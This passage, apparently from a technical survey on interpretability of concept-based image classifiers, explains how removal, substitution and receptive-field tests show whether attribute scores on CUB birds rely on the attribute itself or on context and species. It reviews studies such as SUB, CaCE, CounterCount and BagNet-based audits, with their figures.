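For model R, the measured effect of the wing depends on the location of the control region. The effect is 0.13 compared with the background patch, which is larger than for Q, and −0.30 compared with the head. Both comparisons are correct. Masking a background patch mainly measures how much the mask disturbs the network, provided that the patch contains no useful clue such as cattails. Masking the head measures that disturbance plus any contextual evidence the head supplies. Both controls are needed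 to show that R uses the wing but relies on the head three times as much.

The published studies differ in their controls. Jeon and colleagues report no control region, so the drops they measured could come partly or wholly from disturbing the image, and the true dependence on the attribute region may be even weaker than their percentages suggest. Raman and colleagues used only the regions of other attributes as controls. Their values on CUB, 0.113 and 0.107, show that a part has no special influence on its own attributes. These values don't settle whether the scores depend on the whole bird, as in a model that looks up the species, or merely react to black patches, as P does. Saralajew and colleagues used both random masks and masks on unrelated parts. When they blurred the relevant part, a CEM's scores fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than under a random mask.

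The masks being compared also need to match in size and position, because a large mask disturbs the network more than a small one, and a mask in the centre of the image usually hides more of the bird than one in a corner. Yan and colleagues use such comparisons during training. They choose the other parts of the same object that are closest in area to the target, and add copies of the target's mask shifted elsewhere on the object. A shifted copy has the same outline as the original, so the outline affects both sides of the comparison, but only the original is where the part should be.

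### When a high score survives removal

Even in a well-controlled removal test, a high score after the wing is hidden does not mean that the model made no use of the wing when it was visible. Suppose the blackbird from the earlier example is shown in its marsh, with its black body and with the wing in full view. If the wing and the context each multiply the odds by 40 and are independent given the attribute, the odds are 0.25 × 40 × 40 = 400, for a score of 0.998. Hiding the wing lowers the odds to 10 and the score to 0.91. This ideal reasoner keeps 91 percent of its score, about as much as VLG-CBM did on CUB, even though the wing counted for as much as the context. However, its odds fall by a factor of 40, while those of VLG-CBM fell by a factor of about 2.

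Even the odds can mislead when the evidence overlaps. If the head and the wing carry the same information, a model may use both and still give the same score when one is covered. A model that never uses wings would also give the same score with the wing covered. Covering the wing only removes evidence, and both models can rely on context instead. The two models would give different scores to a bird with the same head, in the same marsh, whose wing is clearly brown.

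## Tests that change the attribute and keep its context

A substitution test changes the attribute in an image and keeps the rest, for example by repainting the blackbird's red wing brown. The argument for replacing an attribute instead of removing it also appears in research on language models. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which measures how faithfully such models explain their answers, points out that a model may still infer a person's race from their name after the race is removed from the question. If the question states a different race instead, the model is less likely to infer one.

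Repainting one bird's wing shows how much the classifier's score depends on the wing when that bird's surroundings stay the same. It doesn't measure how much the score depends on the surroundings, so a complete test has to vary those too.

### Crossing the attribute with its context

The full design needs four versions of an image, one for each combination of attribute and context. For "red wing", the usual context might be a black body in a marsh, and an unusual one a white body on a beach. Suppose a model gives these four "red wing" scores:

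| | Usual context (black body, marsh) | Unusual context (white body, beach) |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Brown wing | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Changing only the wing, within a column, makes a difference of 0.20 in the marsh and 0.25 on the beach, so the direct effect is their average, 0.225. Changing only the context, within a row, makes a difference of 0.60 for a red wing and 0.65 for a brown one, so the context effect is 0.625. The interaction is the difference between the two wing effects, 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05. It is small, so the wing matters about as much in the marsh as on the beach.

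With a threshold of 0.5, this model is right about red wings in marshes and brown wings on beaches, and wrong about the other two combinations. Those two are rare in ordinary photographs, so the model would have high accuracy even though context affects its score almost three times as much as the wing does. The two common combinations aren't enough to separate these effects, because the difference between their scores, 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, is the direct effect plus the context effect. The difference between the two rare combinations, 0.35 − 0.75 = −0.40, is the direct effect minus the context effect, so both effects can be calculated from the two differences.

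The size of an interaction depends on the scale. The red wing multiplies the odds by 6.3 in the marsh and by 4.8 on the beach, so on this scale it seems to count for slightly more in the marsh. The main result, that context has a larger effect than the wing, holds on either scale. On average, context multiplies the odds by about 31 and the wing by about 5.5.

When the interaction is large, average effects can be misleading. Suppose a model gives 0.95 whenever it finds a red wing or a blackbird's body, and 0.10 otherwise. Its direct and context effects are both 0.425, even though the wing adds 0.85 on the beach and nothing in the marsh. A removal test cannot resolve this case of overlapping evidence, but the crossed design reveals it as an interaction of −0.85.

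### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the general formula for such comparisons:

CaCE(C, f) = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is an image, f(I) is a model's output, C is an attribute that is present (1) or absent (0), and E is the average over the images that some process generates. The term do(C = 1) means making the attribute present and leaving everything else unchanged, rather than selecting images that already have it.

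The formula measures different effects depending on f. If C is the red wing and f is the "red wing" score, the formula gives the direct effect averaged over contexts, which is 0.225 in the example above if both contexts are equally common. If f is instead the probability of the class "red-winged blackbird", the formula gives the total effect of the visible wing on the class, whether the wing acts through the "red wing" score, through other scores that its pixels influence, or through the vectors of a CEM. A large effect on the class therefore doesn't show that the "red wing" score contributed to it. Goyal and colleagues computed the effect for class scores, so their results measure the total effect. The formula gives the context effect if f is the "red wing" score and C is the marsh.

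Without the do-operator, the formula only compares images with the attribute to images without it. Suppose nine in ten red wings appear in the usual context, but only one in ten brown wings does. The average score is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.89 for red wings and 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.165 for brown wings. The difference of 0.725 is more than three times the direct effect.

Goyal and colleagues showed that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a correlation in its training data. They trained a network to classify drawings of a single bar as horizontal or vertical, with 90 percent of the horizontal bars coloured red and 90 percent of the vertical bars green. Recolouring a bar had no effect on the trained network's output, but TCAV, a method that looks for attribute directions inside a network, gave colour the highest possible importance, 1.0. When they raised both shares to 99 percent,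 the network did use colour. The true effect was 0.58, while a simple comparison without the do-operator gave 1.00.

Nobody can recolour photographs that exactly, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator on the classifier's own training images to draw pairs meant to differ only in the attribute. In a test with objects pasted into bathroom scenes, where the true effect was 0.694, newly drawn pairs gave an estimate of 0.651, while reconstructing existing images with the attribute flipped gave only 0.345. Goyal and colleagues warn that the generator can learn the same correlations as the classifier, and may draw cars when it should draw bicycles. They suggest testing it with the class itself, which must affect the classifier's output, and with a random attribute that cannot. On pictures of coloured digits, the random attribute had an estimated effect of 0.003. This suggests that noise adds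 little to the estimates, but a random attribute has no correlates, so the check cannot detect a generator that adds a marsh whenever it draws a red wing.

### Correlations set by the experimenter

Rendered scenes avoid this doubt because the experimenter decides which objects appear. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) generated sets of 10,000 pictures, with two to four shapes in each picture. The attributes were the presence of a cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus or icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). The researchers varied how strongly two of the shapes were correlated in the training pictures, then tested the networks on pictures in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

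Accuracy on the torus stayed high at every level of correlation between the torus and the icosphere, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or at lower correlations when there was less training data. At a correlation of 1, the network was right about the torus in 99.5 percent of test pictures and about the icosphere in 43.1 percent. It had apparently learned to detect only the torus and used that to predict both shapes. A network that predicted an icosphere exactly when it detected a torus would be right about the icosphere in about 44 percent of pictures, assuming that pictures with two, three and four different shapes are equally common.

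Which of two paired shapes a network learns seems to depend on how distinctive they are. Accuracy remained mostly intact for cones and tori, but fell to about 45 percent for cubes paired with either of them. When Heidemann and colleagues paired the cube with the sphere, the network learned both partially, with accuracies of 66.1 and 78.4 percent. Accuracy also fell for shapes outside the pair. When cube and cone were perfectly correlated, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 80.7 percent, perhaps because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each shape restored accuracy almost completely for the cylinder, but did little for the cube.

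Accuracy on an ordinary test set, with the same correlations as the training data, did not reveal the problem. One network trained at a correlation of 0.89 looked fine on that measure but failed on what Heidemann and colleagues call independent samples, images that contain only one of the two correlated attributes. These are the two rare cells of the crossed design, found in existing data instead of made by editing. Giving such images more weight in training also helped. At a correlation of 0.88, a weight of 12 raised accuracy on the icosphere from 93.4 to 97.0 percent, and at 0.94, a weight of 14 raised it from 71.9 to 80.6 percent.

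On the CUB birds, accuracy on independent samples was also lower for strongly correlated pairs, such as a yellow belly and yellow underparts. The test can detect a model that infers one attribute from another, such as belly colour from breast colour. But if the labels are class-level, it misses a model that recognises the species and looks up its attributes, because that model does equally well on both kinds of sample.

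### A Blue Jay with a yellow crown

A test for whether a model infers attributes from the species needs birds with attributes their species doesn't normally have. FunnyBirds, a set of rendered imaginary birds with interchangeable parts, includes such birds, but a model has to be trained on it specially. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses realistic generated pictures of CUB species with one attribute replaced, so anyone can test a model already trained on CUB.

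Bader and colleagues' image generator, FLUX.1-dev, had the same bias as the models under test. When prompted for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, it drew an ordinary Blue Jay with a blue one. FLUX is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little predicted noise at each step until an image remains. Their method, tied diffusion guidance, runs two such processes side by side from the same starting noise. One uses the prompt "a photo of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown", and the other uses a prompt for just "a bird" with a yellow crown, which FLUX draws easily.

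At each step, the method compares the two noise predictions element by element. Where they are most alike, it replaces both with their average, and elsewhere each process keeps its own. The share of elements it averages, η, follows a schedule in which time t runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (finished image):

η = 1 for t > t_max, η = ((t − t_min)/(t_max − t_min))^k in between, and η = 0 for t < t_min

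For colours, Bader and colleagues set t_max to 0.9, t_min to 0.2 and k to 10. The two images are therefore identical for the first tenth of the process. At t = 0.8 the method averages 21 percent of the elements, and at t = 0.7 only 3 percent. By then the shared start has pushed the jay's image towards a yellow crown, and its own prompt shapes the rest. The method discards the second image. Patterns are harder, so the first phase lasts until t = 0.6 and the second prompt names a real species. For example, they use a brown thrasher to guide the picture of a cardinal with a spotted breast.

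Many attempts still fail, and Bader and colleagues discarded most of what they generated:

1. They drew 20 unaltered birds of each CUB species and kept the 33 species that a separate classifier always recognised.
2. They kept the 45 attributes that InternVL-2.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images, identified in CUB photographs with at least 90 percent accuracy.
3. For each of the 1,485 combinations, they generated 500 images, removed those in which InternVL did not find the new attribute, and kept the 50 most confident cases. Combinations with fewer than 50 left dropped out, which reduced the number to 831.
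4. Volunteers judged 40 images per attribute. Bader and colleagues then removed attributes with less than 90 percent approval and combinations in which too much else had changed.

SUB contains 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of bird and attribute. The volunteers' ratings of whether the attribute was present averaged 98.9 percent for the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual CUB list. In CUB, when a species has one of these attributes by majority vote, only 57.5 percent of its photographs are individually labeled with it.

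### What the SUB results show about CBMs

Bader and colleagues measured how often a model detects the new attribute, such as the yellow crown, and how often it correctly omits the removed one, the blue crown. For the removed attribute, the table shows the complement, the share of images in which the model still reports it. All figures are percentages, and differences are in percentage points.

| Model | Finds new attribute | Still reports removed attribute | Difference | Attribute accuracy on CUB |
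|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, trained separately | 40.8 | 48.4 | −7.6 | 96.7 |
| CBM, trained jointly | 34.3 | 46.0 | −11.7 | 96.9 |
| CBM, trained separately, image-level labels | 32.8 | 26.4 | +6.4 | 85.3 |
| CBM, trained jointly, image-level labels | 27.1 | 32.9 | −5.8 | 86.0 |
| One CBM per attribute | 0.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 79.4 |
| CEM | 45.7 | 12.8 | +32.9 | 81.3 |
| People | 94.0 | 3.2 | +90.8 | 82.5 |

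Bader and colleagues emphasise the first column, where every model scores below the 50 percent expected by chance. They conclude that the models infer attributes from the class instead of finding them in the image. But a simpler possible explanation for a low figure there is that the model rarely answers "present" for any attribute, a tendency Bader and colleagues note in some of their models. The CBMs trained one attribute at a time are the extreme case. They detected the new attribute in 0.4 percent of images and never marked the removed one as present, so their results give no sign that they infer attributes from the species.

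The second column is better evidence. The separately trained CBM marked a removed attribute, such as a blue crown, as present in 48.4 percent of images, so its problem cannot be a general bias toward answering "absent". A model that answered at random would mark new and removed attributes as present equally often, whatever its overall rate of "present" answers. This CBM and the jointly trained models marked removed attributes as present more often than new ones, so the usual context had more influence on their answers than the attribute itself.

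Still, the CBMs' results are far from those of a model that recognised every jay and simply output the jay's attributes. Such a model would report the removed attribute in every image and the new one in none. The CBMs may use the crown to some extent, or the yellow crown may lead them to identify another species and output its attributes. Scores for the attributes that the edit left alone could separate these explanations, because they should change only if the model identifies a different species. SUB's two measures do not include those scores.

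In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six kinds of CBM, training each three times. On average, the models detected the new attribute in 28 to 34 percent of images and still reported the removed one in 39 to 50 percent. All six kinds reported the removed attribute more often, by 8 to 18 percentage points. The results replicate the general finding for CBMs but not the CEM's advantage. The CEM detected the new attribute in 32.6 percent of images and reported the removed one in 47.7 percent. Its attribute accuracy on CUB was 96 percent, compared with 81.3 percent in the original study, so chance alone cannot explain the difference between the two CEMs.

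### The missing picture of an ordinary Blue Jay

A model trained on photographs could make errors on generated images regardless of the crown's colour. Testing it on a generated Blue Jay with its natural blue crown would control for this. Bader and colleagues made such birds for the first step of their filter, but they ran only the species classifier on them and report no attribute scores.

In a jay with a yellow crown, "yellow crown" is present in an unusual context and "blue crown" is absent from its usual one. An ordinary jay would also complete the crossed design, with the blue crown present in its usual context and the yellow crown absent from an unusual one. If the attributes are comparable on average, the differences in the table are the direct effect minus the context effect, and the differences for ordinary jays would be the sum of the two effects.

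For the separately trained CBM, the direct effect minus the context effect is −0.076. Suppose the model detected the natural attributes of unaltered generated birds 95 percent of the time and wrongly reported absent ones 5 percent of the time. The two effects would then sum to 0.90, giving a direct effect of 0.41 and a context effect of 0.49. If the model performed poorly on generated images and the two rates were 60 and 30 percent, the effects would be only 0.11 and 0.19. The context effect is larger in both cases, but in the first the model makes substantial use of the attribute, while in the second it makes little use of either the attribute or its context. SUB alone cannot determine which case is correct.

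The edit must also preserve the context, which here is the species. The volunteers judged 27 of the 33 species still recognisable in more than half of their images, but only 10 in more than 90 percent. Western grebes, Pacific loons and green violetears were among those that changed most. Bader and colleagues consider this acceptable because they mainly wanted attributes in new combinations, but it is a weakness for separating the two kinds of evidence. A model is less likely to predict a grebe's attributes for a bird that no longer looks like a grebe, so SUB probably understates the influence of the species.

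### Colours and part counts in vision-language models

Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and other models that match images with phrases. The models had to choose one option from a group, such as all crown colours plus "none", so their results are not comparable with those of the CBMs. Random guessing would choose the new attribute in 9.3 percent of images. The models chose it in 39.2 to 46.8 percent, and people in 92.4 percent. The models chose the removed attribute, which is typical of the species, in 18.3 to 26.9 percent, two to three times as often as guessing would. Context therefore misled them too, but they chose the new attribute about twice as often as the removed one.

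An earlier experiment showed that CLIP can assign one object's attribute to another object beside it. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) put pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side and asked CLIP for the colour of one. Shown a lemon and an eggplant, CLIP called the lemon purple. It gave the other object's colour about 80 percent of the time, although its answers were almost perfect when each picture contained only one object. Yamada and colleagues argue that the word "lemon" already accounts for the yellow in the picture, so adding "purple" makes the phrase match the eggplant as well.

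One test used generated images of fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours. For single objects, CLIP still named the colour correctly in about 80 percent of cases, so it could detect a colour that the object's identity did not suggest. With two objects, it chose between their colours almost at random. It had detected both colours but could not assign them to the right objects. Its systematic preference for the wrong colour therefore depended on the usual pairing of colour and object.

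Later work found related errors with plainer images. In *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025), CLIP had to name the colour of a black, white or grey object on a coloured background, and it almost always named the background colour instead. Models can also infer the object from its attribute. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP correctly named 81.0 percent of fruits in a standard test set and 51.3 percent in a set with altered colours. For example, its prediction for a yellow eggplant shifted towards "lemon".

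Researchers often test newer models that answer questions in words by changing the number of parts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used 91 birds and mammals with one extra leg each. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, built a larger test with the control that SUB lacks. They generated 554 pairs of images, one with the usual number of parts and one with an altered number, such as a rabbit with four ears. Across 16 models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, average accuracy was 91.6 percent on the ordinary images and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. Both images in a pair come from the same generator, so their artificial look cannot explain the drop.

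The errors also suggest that the models inferred the number from the subject. On altered images, they gave the usual number in 39.1 percent of cases and another wrong number in 11.4 percent, whereas poor counting alone would have spread the errors more evenly. The models gave the usual number in about two thirds of cases when Alzahrani and colleagues had removed parts, compared with 22 to 36 percent when they had added parts. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. *CDH-Bench* (2026), which also compares ordinary with altered images, finds the same tendency towards the commonsense answer in the strongest models it tested.

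*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that making a model ignore what it knows about the subject can correct answers about altered images but introduce new errors on ordinary ones, so a test needs both kinds of image. Alzahrani and colleagues tried a milder intervention, keeping the parts to be counted sharp and blurring everything else, including the rest of the animal. Accuracy on altered images rose by only 4.3 points. One reason may be that the parts themselves still reveal the subject, since the shape of a leg or a feather is often enough to suggest a bird.

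## Limiting how much of the image each attribute score can see

Removal and substitution tests change only the image, but researchers can also build the network so that each attribute score depends on one small patch of the image. If the patch behind a "red wing" score shows only feathers, the marsh and the head did not contribute to that score, and researchers can establish this without a saliency map or a mask.

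### Receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit in a convolutional network is the region of the image that can affect the unit's value. Its size depends on the layers below the unit. A layer with kernel size k computes each output from a block of k × k neighbouring values in the layer before, and its stride s is the distance between one block and the next. For a simple chain of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r of the receptive field in pixels:

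r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)

Three layers with 3 × 3 kernels and a stride of 1 have a receptive field 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels wide. If the first layer has a stride of 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11. If the second and third layers also use 1 × 1 kernels, they add nothing to the width, which falls to 1 + 2 = 3.

ResNet50, a common backbone for CBMs, has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, while its input images are usually 224 pixels wide. Most of the picture can therefore affect every cell of its last feature maps. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly like a bell curve. In the paper's analysis, the width of the curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, so a network with four times as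 many layers has a receptive field about four times as wide but a bell curve only twice as wide. Distant context can still affect a cell, because only pixels outside the receptive field have no influence, and the curve can widen during training.

### How a BagNet works

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduces the BagNet, a ResNet50 with most of its 3 × 3 kernels replaced by 1 × 1 kernels to keep the receptive field small. The number of kernels replaced determines whether each feature in the last layer depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Even the largest patch covers only about 2 percent of a 224 × 224-pixel image. A linear classifier turns the features of each patch into evidence for every class, and the network averages this evidence over all patches.

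The average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. The design still works well on ordinary photographs. With 33-pixel patches, its top five predictions included the right class for 87.6 percent of ImageNet images.

A small patch excludes distant context but not nearby context. Brendel and Bethge's networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers on a greenish background, because the photographs typically show someone holding up the fish. Similarly, a patch at the edge of a blackbird's wing may contain reeds.

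### How well the attributes alone identify a bird

Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets in an audit of where CBMs and CEMs get their accuracy on the CUB birds. They first tested how accurate a model could be if it knew only a bird's attributes, by training three kinds of classifier to predict the species from a photograph's 112 image-level labels. The best, a small neural network, was right for 37.5 percent of test images, compared with 0.5 percent for random guessing and often more than 70 percent for published CBMs and CEMs.

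Most of those models train on class-level labels, which agree with the image-level labels on about 82 percent of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers marked "definitely" raises agreement to just 84 percent. In about 65 percent of the disagreements, the worker reported an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent, so hidden parts are not the main cause of disagreement.

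According to the audit, a model that relies on the evidence in each photograph would match the class-level labels only about 82 percent of the time, so the usual accuracy of about 95 percent requires inferring attributes from the species. This limit is probably too low, because it treats each worker's answer as the truth. A model that detects attributes more reliably than a single untrained worker could match the majority vote more often without using the species. A CEM trained on image-level labels matched the class-level labels for 84.1 percent of test pairs, but the workers' own answers for only 79.8 percent. These figures fit two explanations: the network averaged out the workers' mistakes, or it inferred typical attributes from the species.

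The 37.5 percent figure has the same weakness. Accurate labels would identify more birds than noisy ones, and an image can show shades that a yes-or-no label omits. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the middle of a rough reference range, not as an upper limit.

### Four routes for class information

The audit lists four design choices that can let class information into attribute scores. Three of them are the receptive field, a shared representation, and joint training. An ordinary CBM computes all its scores from a single feature vector, which encourages features that help with many attributes at once, such as cues to the species. In joint training, class errors directly change the attribute scores.

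The remaining route is the length, or norm, of the feature vector. An ordinary CBM computes the score for attribute i from the feature vector g(x) and a weight vector w_i:

s_i(x) = w_i · g(x) = ‖w_i‖ × ‖g(x)‖ × cos θ_i

The angle θ_i measures how well the image features align with the attribute, but a longer feature vector also raises every positive score. For example, with a cosine of 0.3 and a weight norm of 1, a feature norm of 5 gives a score of 1.5, or a probability of 0.82. Doubling the feature norm raises the probability to 0.95 without changing the alignment.

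In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the feature norm and the number of attributes with saturated scores. When they fixed both norms at 1, attribute accuracy fell only from 82.8 to 81.6 percent, but species accuracy fell from 39.8 to 3.4 percent. They infer that the norm carries class information. Another possible reason for the drop is that fixing the norms limits all scores to the range from −1 to 1, which may make the class predictor harder to train.

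### What happens as the patches shrink

To compare the other routes, Saralajew and colleagues built a single model template with interchangeable components. A backbone computes features for each cell (u, v) of a grid. A separate projection for each attribute turns them into a vector z_i(u, v), and the score is the best match anywhere in the grid with a learned vector p_i:

s_i(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(z_i(u, v), p_i)

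With a BagNet backbone, the value of each score comes from one patch, and its position is known exactly.

After training, they froze the scores and fitted a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the species from only the 112 attribute scores. Its accuracy therefore indicates how much class information the scores carry. The table gives results for class-level labels, in percent. AUC is the probability that an image with the attribute gets a higher score than an image without it, so chance is 50 percent. Unless otherwise stated in the first column, each attribute has its own projection and the model trains only on attribute labels.

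| Version | Attribute accuracy | Attribute AUC | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50, shared projection | 82.5 | 84.0 | 64.7 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, shared projection | 77.2 | 70.5 | 20.6 |
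| BagNet, 33-pixel patches, joint training | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 |

In the first four rows, species accuracy falls from 72 to 16 percent as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a local patch. Because every version used photographs cropped around the bird, much of this information probably comes from other parts of the bird rather than the scenery.

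But small patches also break up direct evidence. A 9-pixel patch can show a colour but not the shape of a beak or the pattern of a wing, and attribute accuracy falls along with species accuracy. The 76.2 percent in the fourth row is even lower than the 79.4 percent of CUB attributes that the CBMs in the SUB experiments got right while almost never predicting "present". The two accuracies are also linked because each species has its own combination of class-level labels, so the predictions of a model that is better at those labels will usually reveal more about the species, whatever evidence it uses.

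But worse attribute prediction can't explain the whole drop. The ResNet50 with a shared projection and the BagNet with 33-pixel patches and separate projections have nearly the same AUC (84.0 and 83.2 percent), but the probe recovers the species in 64.7 percent of cases from the first model's scores and in 42.8 percent from the second's.

The result for joint training is easier to interpret because the backbone and the patches stayed the same. Species accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent while attribute accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent, so training on class errors moved the scores away from the attributes and towards the species. The sweep showed no sign of the expected effect for shared representations. Sharing a projection lowered both accuracies. The audit's explanation is that, with cosine scoring, a single vector cannot point towards both the colour and the pattern of a wing unless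 the vectors learned for them are almost the same.

The BagNet with 33-pixel patches, separate projections, cosine scores and no joint training closes all four routes. Saralajew and colleagues note that its 43 percent is close to the reference of 37.5 percent, and read this as a sign that its scores carry about as much class information as the attributes themselves. However, that model was trained on class-level labels, while the reference comes from image-level labels. The same design reaches only 25 percent when trained on image-level labels.

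### What a change of backbone can establish

A BagNet differs from a ResNet50 in more than its receptive field. Its 1 × 1 kernels have fewer weights, and it shrinks its feature maps less. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, cite the BagNet as an attempt to isolate one property of a network, and warn that side effects of architecture and training are often almost impossible to exclude. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only to show where class information enters, not exactly how much each route contributes. Comparing the three BagNets with each other isolates the receptive field better than comparing a ResNet50 with a BagNet, but the BagNets with smaller patches still have fewer weights.

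A BagNet may also solve a task differently from the network it replaces. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet50 and a BagNet with 33-pixel patches to tell closed outlines from open ones. The ResNet50 was 99.95 percent accurate and the BagNet almost 90 percent. The BagNet apparently did this by detecting the loose end of a short line. When other short lines were added to the pictures, the BagNet failed but the ResNet50 still did well, so the ResNet50 had not depended heavily on that cue. Similarly, the patch that a BagNet uses for "red wing" may not be what an ordinary CBM uses.

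Class information is only an indirect sign of contextual evidence, because either can occur without the other. In the constrained model, which closes all four routes, the scores carried relatively little class information but often came from the wrong part of the bird.

### The head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird

Because each score in the constrained model comes from a known patch, Saralajew and colleagues could check whether that patch was near the right part. They counted a hit if the patch's centre lay within about 34 pixels of the part's keypoint in a 224-pixel image. They used only cases where the part was visible, the worker was fairly sure of the attribute and the model predicted it correctly. The table shows the share of hits for each kind of training label.

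| Part that the attribute describes | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the model located head attributes near the head but usually missed the right part for other attributes. Saralajew and colleagues report that it mostly used the head for body, wing and tail attributes too. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7 percent of the image, so the model probably did worse on tails and legs than a randomly placed point would.

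Training on class-level labels encourages a model to score an attribute using other parts of the image. A species labelled "red wing" keeps that label in every image, even when the wing is hidden or has an unusual colour. If the bird's head identifies the species, it predicts such labels better than the wing does, and the model can use it because the score can draw on any patch.

Image-level labels weaken this incentive because they vary within a species. With them, the ratio of head hits to body hits fell from 4.4 to 1.3. The architecture was the same, so the labels must have caused the change. But the improvement was limited, since localisation of head attributes got worse and tails and legs remained near or below chance. A stricter test used pairs of attributes with the same description but different parts, such as a yellow belly and a yellow crown. The patch was closer to the right part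 than to the other one in 56.9 percent of cases with image-level labels and 51.9 percent with class-level labels, where chance is 50 percent.

### Blurring the part

The audit runs its removal test, including the random masks and masks on unrelated parts, on both the constrained model and the CEM, which were trained on class-level labels. The sizes of their score drops are not comparable because the constrained model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, and the models also differ in backbone, cropping and the cases tested.

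In the constrained model, blurring the part an attribute describes lowered the attribute's score by 0.437 on average. This drop was 0.355 larger than with a random mask but only 0.153 larger than with a mask on an unrelated part. Blurring an unrelated part therefore lowered the score by about 0.28, almost two thirds as much. The average drop was 0.755 for attributes of the head but only 0.135 for attributes of other parts. Like the positions of the patches, this difference suggests that the model relies on the head.

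In the CEM, the drop of 0.034 was only 0.003 larger than the drop from an unrelated mask, so its scores barely depended on the part, although probabilities near 1 move little even when the odds change a lot. Yet blurring the part changed the predicted species in 19.4 percent of cases. The audit gives no such figure for random masks, so some of these changes may be due to the disturbance of the image. Still, a user who watched only the attribute scores would have had little indication of why the species changed.

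### How a CEM bypasses its attribute scores

A CEM can change its class prediction without changing its scores because its class predictor receives a vector for each attribute. To measure how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues compared the model's species accuracy, in percent, with that of linear probes on its scores and on its vectors.

| Model and labels | Model's own prediction | Probe on scores | Probe on vectors |
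|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| CEM, image-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 |
| Ordinary CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | – |
| Ordinary CBM, image-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | – |

With image-level labels, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, while the probe on its vectors was as accurate as the CEM. The information missing from the scores was therefore in the vectors, which users do not inspect. With class-level labels, the gap between the CEM and the probe on its scores was 7 points. Part of that gap may come from the probe itself, since the ordinary CBM has a gap of 3.6 points even though its class predictor uses no vectors.

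Rounding the CEM's scores to 0 or 1 shows how they carry class information. With image-level labels, rounding cut the probe's accuracy from 52.2 to 38.8 percent, close to the accuracy the workers' labels support, so the extra accuracy had come from fine differences between scores. With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference, because zeros and ones that match the species' profile already identify the species. Rounding is a common remedy for leakage, but it can't show whether a model has inferred the attributes from the species.

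### Is some leakage necessary?

Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on only 22 of the 112 CUB attributes to show that a model with an incomplete attribute list needs some leakage to be accurate. A CBM whose class predictor learned from true attribute labels reached 47.6 percent species accuracy. A hybrid CBM, which also passes 500 unlabelled numbers to the class predictor, reached 73.3 percent and predicted the attributes about as well.

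Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let Y be the class, X the image and C the true attributes. The model's representation of attribute i consists of a part C̄_i, which a user overwrites when correcting the attribute, and a remainder R_i. R stands for all the remainders together, and "others" for the attributes other than i or their representations.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything that the image reveals about the class beyond the attributes.
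- Localisation: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, others) ≈ I(Y; C_i | others). The part that the user overwrites adds as much about the class as the true attribute does.

To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the class error when all attribute scores are replaced by their true values. With this term, the hybrid model also used the attributes much as the stricter CBM did. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs per species, compared with 2.0 without the term.

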